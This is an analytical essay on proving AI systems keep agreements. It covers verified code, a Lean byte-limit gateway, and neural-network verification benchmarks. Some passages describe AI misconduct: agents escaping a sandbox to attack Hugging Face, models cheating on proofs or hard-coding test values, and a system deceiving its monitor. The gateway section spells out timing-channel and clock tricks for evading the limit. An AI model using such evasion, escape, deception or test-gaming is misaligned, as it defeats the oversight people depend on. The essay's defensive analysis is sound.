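Cryptography is well suited to AI-written proofs because published standards define exactly what many of its programs should compute. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, an AI system that verified two libraries without changing their executable code. For the first, people supplied the specifications of its main functions and a collection of trusted facts about arithmetic. CryptoProver wrote all the intermediate specifications and proofs, and the Verus verifier checked them. Verifying this library took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99. The second library implements ChaCha20, a widely used encryption method, and CryptoProver verified it against a specification of the published standard.

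A larger project, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), used AI agents to prove about 5,100 theorems in 125,000 lines. These proofs are longer than people would have written, but most are manageable. More than half of the lines belong to theorems whose proofs are under 100 lines, and only 14 proofs exceed 500. The paper also reports that models still try to "cheat". Microsoft is using the same tools for SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, which it is rewriting in Rust. "We are verifying code faster than we can write it," Son Ho of the SymCrypt team said, according to Lean's developers.

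Operating systems are harder because many activities run at once and interfere with one another. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) reports that in 2025 language models could prove only 38% of a sample of theorems from FSCQ, a file system that people had already verified. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a far more ambitious project, in which many Claude Code agents work in parallel on proofs about xv6, a small teaching operating system. They use Rocq, another proof assistant, and the project has reached 1.6 million lines.

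The agents also write most of the specifications for individual parts of xv6, and people don't have to trust these. If the specification of one function is too weak or conflicts with another, the proof of the main theorem about the whole system fails, and Rocq reports the error. People therefore need to review only the main theorem, the definitions it uses and the axioms behind it. This is encouraging for an agreement about a large system, since nobody could review thousands of internal specifications. But this approach works only if one main theorem covers everything that matters. The zlib project had no theorem that connected the archive code to the rest, so no proof failed when that code had no specification.

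Distributed systems, in which several computers must coordinate, may be a closer model for an agreement between parties. Veil, a tool built on Lean, can prove that a protocol works for any number of computers or produce a sequence of events in which it fails. De Moura reports that its developers used it to verify Rabia, a protocol that lets computers agree on a common result. In the process, they found an inconsistency in an earlier formal verification of Rabia, which two other tools had missed. For simpler protocols, Claude Code can find most of the necessary invariants within minutes.

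Ilya Sergey, who leads the group behind Veil, worked with Claude to verify a safety checker for Move, a language for financial contracts. They produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days, and Sergey estimated that the work would have taken five or six months without AI. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Lean's developers note that new proof strategies still needed human insight.

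### How programs differ from mathematics

Proofs about programs are long mostly because they involve many small details, which suits AI provers. Agents can divide a large program into thousands of small theorems and work on them in parallel, as the cryptography and xv6 projects did. The failures on AEGIS show that even short programs can be difficult, but half an hour is little time compared with what people would allow for a proof their safety would depend on.

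Specifications are a bigger obstacle. Mathematicians usually state a conjecture precisely before anyone tries to prove it. Compression formats and encryption methods have published standards, but most software has only its code, some tests and its users' expectations. AI systems also write code much faster than people can decide what it should do. De Moura gives the example of a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents wrote in two weeks for under $20,000. It could compile Linux, but it included values chosen just to pass the tests, and nobody had proved it correct. An agreement with a superintelligent system would also lack a published standard, and the system would probably include neural networks as well as ordinary code.

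Programs also change, and a small change can break a long proof. The developers of seL4 had to organise their proofs to make repairs easier. AI provers reduce this problem. ImperialViolet's author wrote a decompressor for Zstandard, another compression format, and asked several language models to prove four properties of the tables it builds. The models did this in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription, though they first had to rewrite the code to make it easier to reason about. The decompressor was also ten times slower than the standard one. The author then tried to prove fast machine code equivalent to functions in Lean, but succeeded only with tiny functions.

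If the system is ordinary code, people relying on an agreement could probably afford a new proof for every update at 2026 prices. The specification could stay the same between versions, so they would not have to review it again. They could reject any update that came without a proof, but only if they still controlled which version ran.

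## Which terms of an agreement can be written as theorems

People agree on what a sorting program should do, but the promises they might want from a superintelligent system vary widely in how easily they can be stated formally. Tegmark and Omohundro mention three: that the system never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons. Whether it lies depends partly on what it believes, whether it escapes depends on how a whole system behaves, and whether it invents bioweapons depends on what its designs would do to people's bodies. A limit on communication is easier to state than any of these, because a small program can enforce it.

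| Kind of term | Example | What the formal statement contains | What lacks an agreed definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit enforced by a small program | A gateway sends at most 1,000 bytes a day | The program's code, a count and a bound | Little, apart from what counts as sending |
| Safety property of a whole system | The system never escapes from its data centre | A model of every component and connection, the starting states and the forbidden states | Escape, and what counts as a copy of the system |
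| Aims or honesty | The system never lies | Its assertions, its beliefs and a rule for reading both from its internal state | Belief, intention, deception |
| Effects in the world | The system never seriously harms anyone | A model of the world, including people | Harm, causation |

A prover can start work on a term only after someone has supplied the missing definitions.

### A byte limit, proved in full

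Suppose an agreement lets an AI system communicate only through a gateway, a small program that sends at most B bytes a day. The gateway counts the bytes it has sent since midnight. When the system submits a message of n bytes, the gateway checks whether the count plus n is at most B. If so, it sends the message and adds n to the count. Otherwise it blocks the message and leaves the count unchanged.

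Let B be 1,000, and suppose the gateway has already sent 940 bytes. A request for 80 bytes would bring the total to 1,020, so the gateway refuses it. A request for 60 would bring the total to exactly 1,000, so the gateway sends the message. In Lean, the rule and the proof are:

```lean
def step (B sent n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if sent + n ≤ B then sent + n else sent

def run (B : Nat) : Nat → List Nat → Nat
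  | sent, [] => sent
  | sent, n :: rest => run B (step B sent n) rest

theorem step_safe (B sent n : Nat) (h : sent ≤ B) :
    step B sent n ≤ B := by
  unfold step
  split <;> omega

theorem never_over (B : Nat) (requests : List Nat) :
    ∀ sent : Nat, sent ≤ B → run B sent requests ≤ B := by
  induction requests with
  | nil => intro sent h; exact h
  | cons n rest ih =>
    intro sent h
    exact ih (step B sent n) (step_safe B sent n h)
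```

Here `step` gives the count after one request, and `run` gives the count after a whole list of them. The invariant is that the count is at most B:

1. At midnight the count is 0, which is at most B.
2. Suppose the count is at most B when a request arrives. If the gateway sends the message, the new count is a total that it has just compared with B. If it refuses, the count stays the same. In both cases the count is still at most B.
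3. By induction, the count is at most B after any number of requests.

The theorem covers every possible list of requests. The requests made up to any moment of the day form such a list, so the theorem holds throughout the day. The proof uses no facts about the AI system, so it holds however cleverly the system chooses its requests, and people don't have to understand the system for a term of this kind.

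### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is only about the count, so it would also hold for a gateway that sent every message and never raised the count. A better specification would include a record of the messages sent and require their sizes to add up to the count. The same kind of induction can prove this property.

Even then, the gateway allows unlimited empty messages, because adding 0 never takes the total over B. In each of the day's 86,400 seconds, the system could either send an empty message or not. To a recipient who can see when messages arrive, that would convey 86,400 bits, or 10,800 bytes, which is more than ten times the limit. Counting each message as at least one byte would limit the number of messages. But the system could still send 1,000 one-byte messages at seconds of its choosing, and the choice of seconds would convey nearly 1,000 bytes more. To prevent this,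 the gateway would have to release messages on a fixed schedule.

The clock is another weak point. The system could send 1,000 bytes just before midnight and 1,000 just after, and if it could change the clock, it could reset the count at any time. The theorem also doesn't cover what the bytes mean. A thousand bytes can hold about 170 words of English or 31 encryption keys, and a short message to the right person could do a lot of damage.

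The largest omission from a byte limit on the gateway is any channel that bypasses the gateway. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) discusses a case from July 2026, when OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks inside an isolated environment that it had tested and validated. The agents escaped through a package registry, which had some access to the internet, and roughly 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor blocks only what passes through it. A byte limit therefore needs a second theorem, that every path out of the system goes through the gateway, and that is a claim about the whole system.

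### Why tests cannot replace the proof

The symbols in Kang and Kim's title refer to two kinds of statement. A Σ₁ statement claims that at least one thing passes some finite check, and a Π₁ statement claims that everything does. "This theorem has a proof" and "Some input makes this program break its rule" are both Σ₁, so a single proof establishes the first and a single such input establishes the second. "No input makes this program break its rule" is Π₁. One bad input refutes it, but no number of harmless inputs can establish it.

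Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, but many programs use 64-bit numbers, which can overflow, as they did in Lean's runtime. If the gateway used 64-bit numbers, tests could miss the resulting fault. Suppose the count is 940 and the system submits a request with a stated size of 2⁶⁴ − 500 bytes. The sum comes out as 440, so the gateway approves the request. At this count, only 940 of the roughly 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible sizes cause the fault, so a tester running a million random tests a second would need about 600 years on average to hit one. An experienced tester would try very large numbers early, but only because this mistake is well known. Someone trying to prove the 64-bit version correct would get stuck at the addition even if they had never heard of the problem.

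Kang and Kim use the distinction to explain why similar AI systems can succeed in mathematics and cause a disaster in security. In both cases a model proposes candidates and a program checks them. When mathematicians search for a proof and fail, they lose only the money they spent on the search. People who rely on a sandbox depend on there being no exploit, and a failed search for one does not establish that.

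Better AI testers don't remove this limit. Kang and Kim prove that any automatic tester that always reaches a verdict will miss violations in infinitely many unsafe programs. If it missed only finitely many, adding a table of those programs to correct its verdicts would produce a procedure that classified every program correctly, which is impossible. The theorem covers all possible programs, so it doesn't show how often a good tester would be wrong about the programs people write.

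### One program versus all programs

No procedure can correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe, because it could then solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether any given program will ever stop. Given any program M and a program Q that breaks the safety rule, we can build a program that simulates M and, if M stops, runs Q. This combined program breaks the rule exactly when M stops, so determining whether it is safe would also determine whether M stops.

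This result doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, and the gateway has such a proof. An agreement needs a proof only about the program it covers. Kang and Kim recommend designing a system with a safety proof before deploying it, rather than building it first and hoping to find a proof later.

Some safe programs have no proof of safety, at least if we imagine computers with unlimited memory. One example is a program that goes through all possible proofs from Lean's axioms and sends a forbidden message if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, the program never sends the message. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, consistent axioms like these can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove this program safe either. The example is artificial, and few promises would depend on such a question.

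### If the system declines to supply a proof

If a system doesn't provide a proof that people ask for, it may intend to break the promise. But the formal statement may also be false because of a drafting mistake, or true but with no proof that the system can find. Or the system may have a proof and keep it private, perhaps because the proof would reveal how the system works. People can't tell from a long failed search whether no proof exists or the prover just hasn't found it yet.

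Kang and Kim treat assurance as all or nothing, so on their account a failed search for a proof gives no assurance either way. But a failed search can still change how likely people should think the term is to be true, depending on how likely the system was to prove it if it were true. Suppose people consider a term 80% likely to be true. If the system would prove such a term nine times out of ten when it is true, its failure should lower their estimate to about 29%. If it would succeed only one time in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 78%. Failure to prove a simple byte limit would therefore be alarming, whereas failure to prove that a huge system can never escape might mean very little.

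To find out why a system failed to prove a theorem about itself, people could give the same statement to other provers or ask for a counterexample. They could also ask the system for proofs about harmless programs of similar size and complexity. If it proved those easily and failed only on the theorem about itself, inability would be a less likely explanation.

The agreement could also make permission conditional on a proof, so that the system would gain nothing by declining to provide one. Tegmark and Omohundro propose this for hardware, which would run only programs that have a proof of compliance. But the rule works only while people can withhold something the system needs.

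### The four conditions behind a safety proof

A proof that the checker accepts guarantees safety only if, as Kang and Kim explain, four conditions hold:

1. The checker accepts only genuine proofs.
2. The axioms are consistent.
3. The definitions express what people mean by safety.
4. The deployed system can do nothing that the model in the proof cannot do.

The soundness bugs of 2026 were in the checker, while misformalisation is an error in the definitions. Kang and Kim attribute the July escape to a different problem, a mismatch between the model and the deployed system. The tested model included the package registry as a way to fetch packages, but the real registry could also make requests to other servers. A valid proof about that model would not have stopped the agents from escaping.

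The condition on the axioms has not come up in any of the incidents. Inconsistent axioms prove every statement, so a safety proof from them would be worthless. If the axioms are consistent, any Π₁ statement they prove is true. Suppose they prove that the gateway's count never exceeds B, but on some list of requests it does. That list is finite, so anyone can calculate the count step by step, and the calculation is itself a proof that the count exceeds B. The axioms would then prove both a statement and its negation. Consistent axioms can't do this, so the safety theorem must be true.

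Stronger axioms can prove weaker ones consistent, but then people have to trust the stronger ones. A safety proof therefore always depends on something unproved. Kang and Kim still think it is worth replacing an untested claim about a new system with a claim that all other proofs share and that mathematicians have studied for about a century.

A superintelligent prover might conceivably find a contradiction in the axioms that mathematicians have missed. Independent kernels would not protect against this, because each would correctly accept any proof that followed from the axioms. The risk seems small, and people could reduce it further by asking for proofs that use weaker axioms. The proof about the gateway needs only elementary arithmetic.

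### Safety properties of whole systems

If a system violates a safety property, it does so at a definite moment. "The system will shut down after it receives the command" is not a safety property, because however long people wait, the system might still shut down later. Adding a deadline, as in "The system will shut down within ten seconds of the command", makes it one. People drafting an agreement should therefore attach deadlines to promises of action.

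To state that a system never escapes, people would have to describe each component, what it can do, which inputs an adversary controls, and which states count as an escape. The proof would then need an invariant for the whole arrangement. This is a lot of work, but it doesn't always require a specification for every part. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. People can state formally that the car must not hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise one correctly.

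Escape is harder to define. A rule that no exact copy of the system's files may leave the data centre would not cover a slightly altered copy, which might be just as capable, or a detailed description, which might let someone else build a similar system. A rule that covers everything that could help someone rebuild the system may forbid most useful communication.

People could start work on narrower terms without resolving what counts as a copy. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, and AI hardware that works only in a certain place, stops after a set time or has a remote off switch. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the login requirement quite easy to specify. These terms wouldn't prevent every escape, but they could limit the computing power available to a system.

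### Aims and honesty

The promise never to lie looks simple in logical notation. For every time t and sentence s, it requires

Asserts(t, s) → Believes(t, s).

The two predicates are hard to define for a system that consists mostly of learned numbers. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a proof about beliefs would need a reliable way to extract them, which is difficult when people don't understand how the system works. They also describe specifications that use neural networks to represent concepts nobody can define by hand. If one network judged what another believed, the theorem would guarantee only that the first network never detected a lie, and a capable system might learn to deceive that network. Even with a perfect definition of belief, the theorem would not rule out true statements chosen to mislead.

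Aims raise a similar problem. Researchers often represent an aim as a reward function, which assigns a score to each outcome. They can try to infer the function from behaviour, but many functions can fit the same behaviour, even with unlimited data. For example, one system might aim to keep an agreement, while another aims to keep it only until breaking it is safe. The two would behave identically until that opportunity arrived.

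Dalrymple and colleagues discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the relationship between a human and an AI system as a game. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on, so the system has to learn this from the human's behaviour. People might prove that a system plays this game well, but the proof would rely on a model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want, and no such model has been established.

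People can replace some promises about honesty with promises about conduct. For example, they could ask for proof that auditors receive exactly the log the gateway wrote, which is an ordinary safety property, instead of proof that the system has no wish to deceive them. But no log can replace an honest answer to an open question, such as whether the system knows of a loophole in the agreement, and people would badly want to rely on that answer.

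### Effects in the world

The most ambitious terms are promises about the outside world. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, with three parts: a world model, which predicts what would happen after each possible output of an AI system; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the model. The result may be only a proof that the probability of harm stays below some limit.

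Harm and causation are difficult to define even in everyday cases. Suppose the system advises a city to close a dangerous junction, and a driver on the new route dies in a crash. The advice contributed to that death, but it may have prevented five others. Dalrymple and colleagues cite formal theories of harm and causation, but acknowledge that neither concept is easy to formalise in general and that people disagree about borderline cases. They also warn against simple substitutes, because a measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it.

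A promise not to take over has the same problem. A formal version would have to distinguish a takeover from people gradually and voluntarily handing decisions to a system that gives good advice, and there is no agreed way to do that.

The world model has attracted the most criticism. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* collects several objections from Andrew Dickson, who argues that proofs would apply only to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. In his example, engineers verified that the Perseverance lander's software would run as designed, but they had no proof that the craft would land safely on Mars or that a transistor wouldn't fail. He also argues that accurate predictions would require detailed measurements of the starting conditions, and that any guarantees would cover only short periods.

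The reply is that a model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees may be enough for a safety proof, even without complete data about the starting conditions. Dickson also describes the proposal as a search for proofs of a 0% failure rate, and Agustin_Martinez_Suñe objects that the specification can include probabilities. That objection holds for the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, but Tegmark and Omohundro do write about systems that provably cannot do harm.

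Guarantees that cover only a short time can also be useful. Engineers can pair a powerful controller with a simple, trusted one and prove only that, over the next few steps, the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety. They then repeat the check as the system runs. This works well for a machine that can cool down or a car that can stop, but not for keeping a secret, because no controller can undo a leak after someone has read the message.

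Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula that shows why long guarantees are harder. If a model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, a proof over n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this lower bound is 99% over 100 steps but only 37% over 10,000. An agreement meant to last decades would need an extremely reliable model or frequent renewal.

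People are the hardest part of the world to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible human behaviours and proving that the specification holds for all of them. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could do this for human psychology, or specify that a system won't exploit it. If the model includes every reaction a person might have, the proof fails, because some reaction to almost any message leads to harm. Including fewer reactions may let the proof succeed, but the model may then omit how a real person would react, and a superintelligent system might be very good at finding that reaction.

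Biology presents the same choice between a broad promise and a provable one. Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems that design molecules to release only designs that are provably safe for humans. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the modelling this needs would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues propose a narrower guarantee, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A small program could enforce that by checking each order against a list of them, but it wouldn't stop a new pathogen.

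*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe general AI was feasible and pointed out that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant after the next revision. Dalrymple and colleagues reasonably answer that current theories are extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. But they concede that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous without facts about human cells.

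When a guarantee depends on a world model, there is good reason to monitor the running system for signs that the model is wrong. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* supports such monitoring but goes too far in calling it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". However, the more an agreement relies on monitoring, the less people can verify before they commit, and verifying in advance was the main attraction of a proof.

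### Agreements that depend on proofs from both sides

Dalrymple and colleagues compare proof certificates to the inspections that made some nuclear treaties possible, because both let parties cooperate without trusting one another. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the checks into the agreement itself. Their "provable contracts" are secure devices that check whether an action meets a formal rule before allowing it. Meta-contracts are rules for how people may change these contracts, for instance by a vote. A theorem could guarantee that no amendment takes effect without enough votes, but it couldn't guarantee that the system hadn't manipulated the voters, because that would again require a model of human psychology.

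Researchers have also studied agreements in which each side is a program that can read the other's code. Their usual example is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described a program, often called FairBot, that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its axioms prove only true statements, it cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return, so no opponent can exploit it.

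Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to need the other to cooperate first. This follows from applying Löb's theorem to the statement that both programs cooperate. By that theorem, if the axioms prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then they prove the statement itself.

1. Suppose S has a proof. Each program can then prove that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and S is true.
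2. The axioms can establish this just from the code of the two programs.
3. By Löb's theorem, the axioms therefore prove S.
4. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

This version lets the programs search for proofs without limit. Andrew Critch later proved a similar result for programs that consider only proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough.

The result is an example of program equilibrium, in which each player chooses a program and no player would gain by switching programs. It shows that two AI systems with readable code could make binding agreements without courts or penalties. People can't join such an agreement in the same way, because nobody can prove a theorem about how a person or a government will behave. But people could let software carry out part of their side, such as releasing computing time whenever the AI system supplies a valid proof. A superintelligent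 system could get an equally strong guarantee from people only for the promises they had handed over to a program.

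## Proofs about learned systems and the machines that run them

The gateway's invariant came directly from a few lines of code, but a neural network has no comparable code to study. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and one more stored number, and applies a fixed function, often max(0, z), which turns negative values into zero. Training adjusts these stored numbers, the network's parameters, until the outputs are good. A large language model can have hundreds of billions of parameters, with no written record of what any of them is for.

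The program that runs a network is short, and people could prove it correct. But the same program can run both a network that satisfies a specification and one that violates it, because the two differ only in their parameters. Anyone who wants to prove a theorem about the network's behaviour has to find an invariant in those parameters, with no written design to suggest one.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier treating a language model as a black box may have to try every possible input. This is infeasible, because a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens.

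### Following a range of inputs through a network

Bound propagation follows a whole range of inputs through the network, one layer at a time. Take a unit that computes max(0, 2x − 1), where x can be any number from 0 to 1:

1. 2x lies between 0 and 2.
2. 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1.
3. max(0, 2x − 1) lies between 0 and 1.

Three small calculations cover infinitely many inputs, and in this case the final range is exact. The method works the same way for a layer with thousands of units.

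The ranges become too wide when several parts of a network depend on the same input. Suppose the next unit subtracts this result from x, and people want to prove that

y = x − max(0, 2x − 1)

is never negative. This is true, since y rises from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0. But the interval method treats x and the first unit's output as independent numbers between 0 and 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1 for y.

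A better method keeps each unit's output between two straight lines. Write z for 2x − 1. When z is between −1 and 1, max(0, z) is at most (z + 1)/2, which equals x. Therefore y is at least x − x = 0, as required. For the upper limit, max(0, z) is at least z/2, which equals x − ½, so y is at most ½. Both limits are exact. The slope of the lower line can be chosen, and a slope of 0 would have shown only that y is at most 1. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes how the leading tool, α,β-CROWN, searches for the best slopes.

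If the lines are still too far apart, the tool treats negative and positive values of z as separate cases. Within each case, the unit's output is a straight line. But each unit split this way can double the number of cases, so 300 units could produce 2³⁰⁰ cases. The general problem is NP-complete for networks of this kind, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

Loose bounds get much worse in deeper networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some layers of small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The bounds shifted by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by nearly 800 in a six-layer one.

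### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Developers of these tools compete every year in VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. The properties included these:

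| Property | Network | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Turn advice to aircraft meets rules for avoiding collisions | ACAS Xu | 13,000 |
| A control system stays within safety limits from every permitted state | cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 |
| Rewording a sentence doesn't change how the network classifies it | safeNLP | 4,000 |
| Tiny changes to an image don't change its label | vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 |
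| The same, for larger images | VGG-16 | 138 million |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers had Claude Code write it over two months, mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, and the competition recorded no wrong results for it.

The field is growing faster than the networks it tries to verify. Eleven teams took part, up from eight a year earlier (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The largest network, VGG-16, comes from a 2022 benchmark, and only 18 tasks used it. The two vision transformers were designed to be shallow and narrow because transformers are so hard to verify. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly.

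Training a network to be easier to verify allows more to be proved about it, but makes it less accurate. For one pair of networks trained this way, α,β-CROWN could prove that about 35% of test images would keep their correct label under small changes, but the networks labelled only about 57% of the unchanged images correctly.

Most of these properties are also much narrower than an agreement term. A robustness proof covers only images very close to one photograph, so each new photograph needs its own proof. The control benchmark covers every permitted state, but each state consists of only two to six numbers.

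The sentence benchmark comes closest to a guarantee about behaviour, since part of it concerns whether a chatbot will recognise that someone is asking if it is human. Sentence-BERT, a language model, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a tiny second network classifies the list. The tools verify only the second network. The proof covers a box around the numbers for a sentence and some rewordings of it, but other rewordings may fall outside the box.

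When a tool reports that a property holds, people usually have to trust the result without a proof they can check. NeuralSAT, the tool that came fourth, gave 94 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues list requiring tools to supply proofs as a longer-term goal. Until then, accepting a favourable result means trusting a large program running on a graphics processor. Checking proofs with a small kernel would make that trust unnecessary.

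### Networks in Lean

*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) tries to bring this work into Lean by defining networks there, so that theorems and calculations can refer to the same object. On 30 robustness tasks with handwritten digits, its Lean checker confirmed 6. An ordinary solver outside Lean reported 13, but nobody had replayed the stronger results in Lean.

Even the six confirmed results depend on the compiled code and the processor as well as Lean's kernel. To save time, the checker used the computer's built-in floating-point numbers, which store only a limited number of digits. The kernel cannot check proofs about these numbers without extra assumptions.

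*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) presents a Lean theorem about much larger models, but the theorem's assumptions are its weak point. The method divides a language model into blocks and builds an explicit replacement for each. The theorem limits how far the rebuilt model can differ from the original, assuming that each replacement is accurate on every input and that no block magnifies errors too much. Andric applied the method to models of up to 3 billion parameters.

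But Andric measured the accuracy only on sampled prompts, and one test on GPT-2 used just two. The replacements also had the same weights as the originals, so close agreement is not surprising. He says these measurements don't guarantee accuracy on all inputs. Anyone given such a theorem about a superintelligent system would need to read its assumptions as carefully as its conclusion, because Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from assumptions nobody has proved.

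### Shorter proofs from understanding

Understanding how a network works might let people prove things about it without following every number. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on 151 tiny transformers, each with about 8,300 parameters. Each model has to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and on average the models are right 99.92% of the time.

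A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to determine how much each input affects the output. In these models, each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, so the largest usually dominates, and the model copies it to the output. The order of the four numbers has little effect.

A proof can ignore all this and run the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. Or it can use the explanation to examine attention and copying separately, and to consider only sequences with at most three different values. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and compared the amount of calculation each required with the accuracy it guaranteed:

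| Proof | Calculations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Separate attention from copying | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |

Understanding the model made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 lowered the guarantee by another 25 points. The guarantee depended on more than length, since a cruder argument about as long as the shortest one in the table guaranteed only 35%.

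The guarantees weaken because the explanation leaves out small, irregular parts of the network. Deleting one of these parts barely changes the model's accuracy, but a proof about the actual model must allow for the worst way all of them could combine.

These guarantees are also about averages. A proof of 95% accuracy doesn't identify the inputs that make up the other 5%, and a party trying to escape an agreement would look for those inputs. Ruling out a forbidden output would require a guarantee of 100%. Most of these models make mistakes, so even running every input could not provide that guarantee.

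Researchers have since extended the approach. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains and proves how one layer of a small arithmetic network works, which earlier studies had left unexplained. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes claims about what parts of a small language model do on single inputs and extends them to sets of similar inputs, such as those built from five paraphrases of a sentence.

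People wrote the early compact proofs by hand for each model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how a crosscoder could automate this work. A crosscoder is a second network that represents the activity in all of a model's layers with one shared list of features, many of which people can interpret. The method works in principle, but for whole models the guarantees are still vacuous, meaning they rule out nothing. The paper's main test model has 33 million parameters and writes simple children's stories.

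The problem is again how errors accumulate. If a layer can magnify an earlier error by a factor K and adds a new error e, then

error after the layer ≤ K · (error before it) + e.

Suppose e is 0.01 and the model has twelve layers. With K = 1, the total error is at most 0.12. With K = 2, the bound rises to about 41, which is useless if the outputs are around 1. The real error may be tiny, but proving that would require knowing how the errors from different layers cancel.

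### The distance to frontier models

Developers seldom publish the size of the most capable models. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, the prover from April 2025, has 671 billion parameters and can serve as a reference point, although a system capable enough to need a treaty might be much larger.

| Network | Parameters | What the guarantee covers | Yardstick is larger by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues' transformer | 8,300 | average accuracy over all inputs | 80 million times |
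| VNN-COMP vision transformers | 76,000 | inputs near one image | 9 million times |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | inputs near one image | 5,000 times |
| Andric's largest model | 3 billion | sampled prompts only | 220 times |

The gap is therefore nearly four orders of magnitude for the largest image classifier in the competition and about seven for the competition's transformers. It is almost eight for the only guarantee in the table that covers every input. These figures probably understate the difficulty, because the number of cases can grow exponentially with model size and because nobody has a formal statement of what a large model should never do.

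### Proving only the program around the network

People could prove things about the ordinary code between the network and the outside world without proving anything about the network itself. For example, the gateway's theorem uses no facts about the network, so people could enlarge or retrain the network without needing a new proof.

AI-written proofs so far support this approach best. AI systems have verified production-quality cryptographic libraries, and agents are working on a proof of a small operating system, in which people would have one main theorem to review. A gateway, a log or a lock on certain commands would be no harder to specify than those libraries or that operating system.

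The surrounding program has to cover every route out of the system. Kang and Kim point out that if the routes are few enough to list, people can check them all directly, and the remaining risk is that the list doesn't match the real system. In July 2026 a sandbox failed through a route its tests had not covered.

This approach also works only for promises that a program can enforce by checking outputs. Code can count bytes or refuse a command, but it can't tell whether an honest-looking paragraph is meant to manipulate its reader. One could add a small verified network as a filter, as the sentence benchmark paper suggests. The proof would cover the filter, but how well the filter judges text would still depend on its training and on whatever unverified model prepared its inputs.

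### Rewriting the network as ordinary code

The system could instead replace the part of itself that matters for the agreement with an ordinary program and prove that program correct. This would be trivial for the tiny transformers, because anyone who knows that a model is supposed to find the largest of four numbers can replace it with a one-line program that always gets the right answer.

AI systems can do this kind of work when the task has a clear specification. Claude converted zlib to Lean, but zlib was already an ordinary program, and compression has an obvious test of success. Developers use neural networks mainly for tasks that nobody knows how to program, such as recognising a pedestrian or judging whether a request is dangerous. A prover would have no specification for these tasks to prove the new code against. It could try to prove that the code behaves like the network, but that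 would again be a theorem about the network.

Attempts to describe networks in simpler terms still leave a lot out. In *Interactions between crosscoder features*, replacing a layer's activity with the crosscoder's description of it preserved over 90% of the layer's contribution to the model's performance for the first layer, but only 13% for the last. The rewritten program would also have to include whatever accounts for the missing 87%, or it would perform much worse than the original model.

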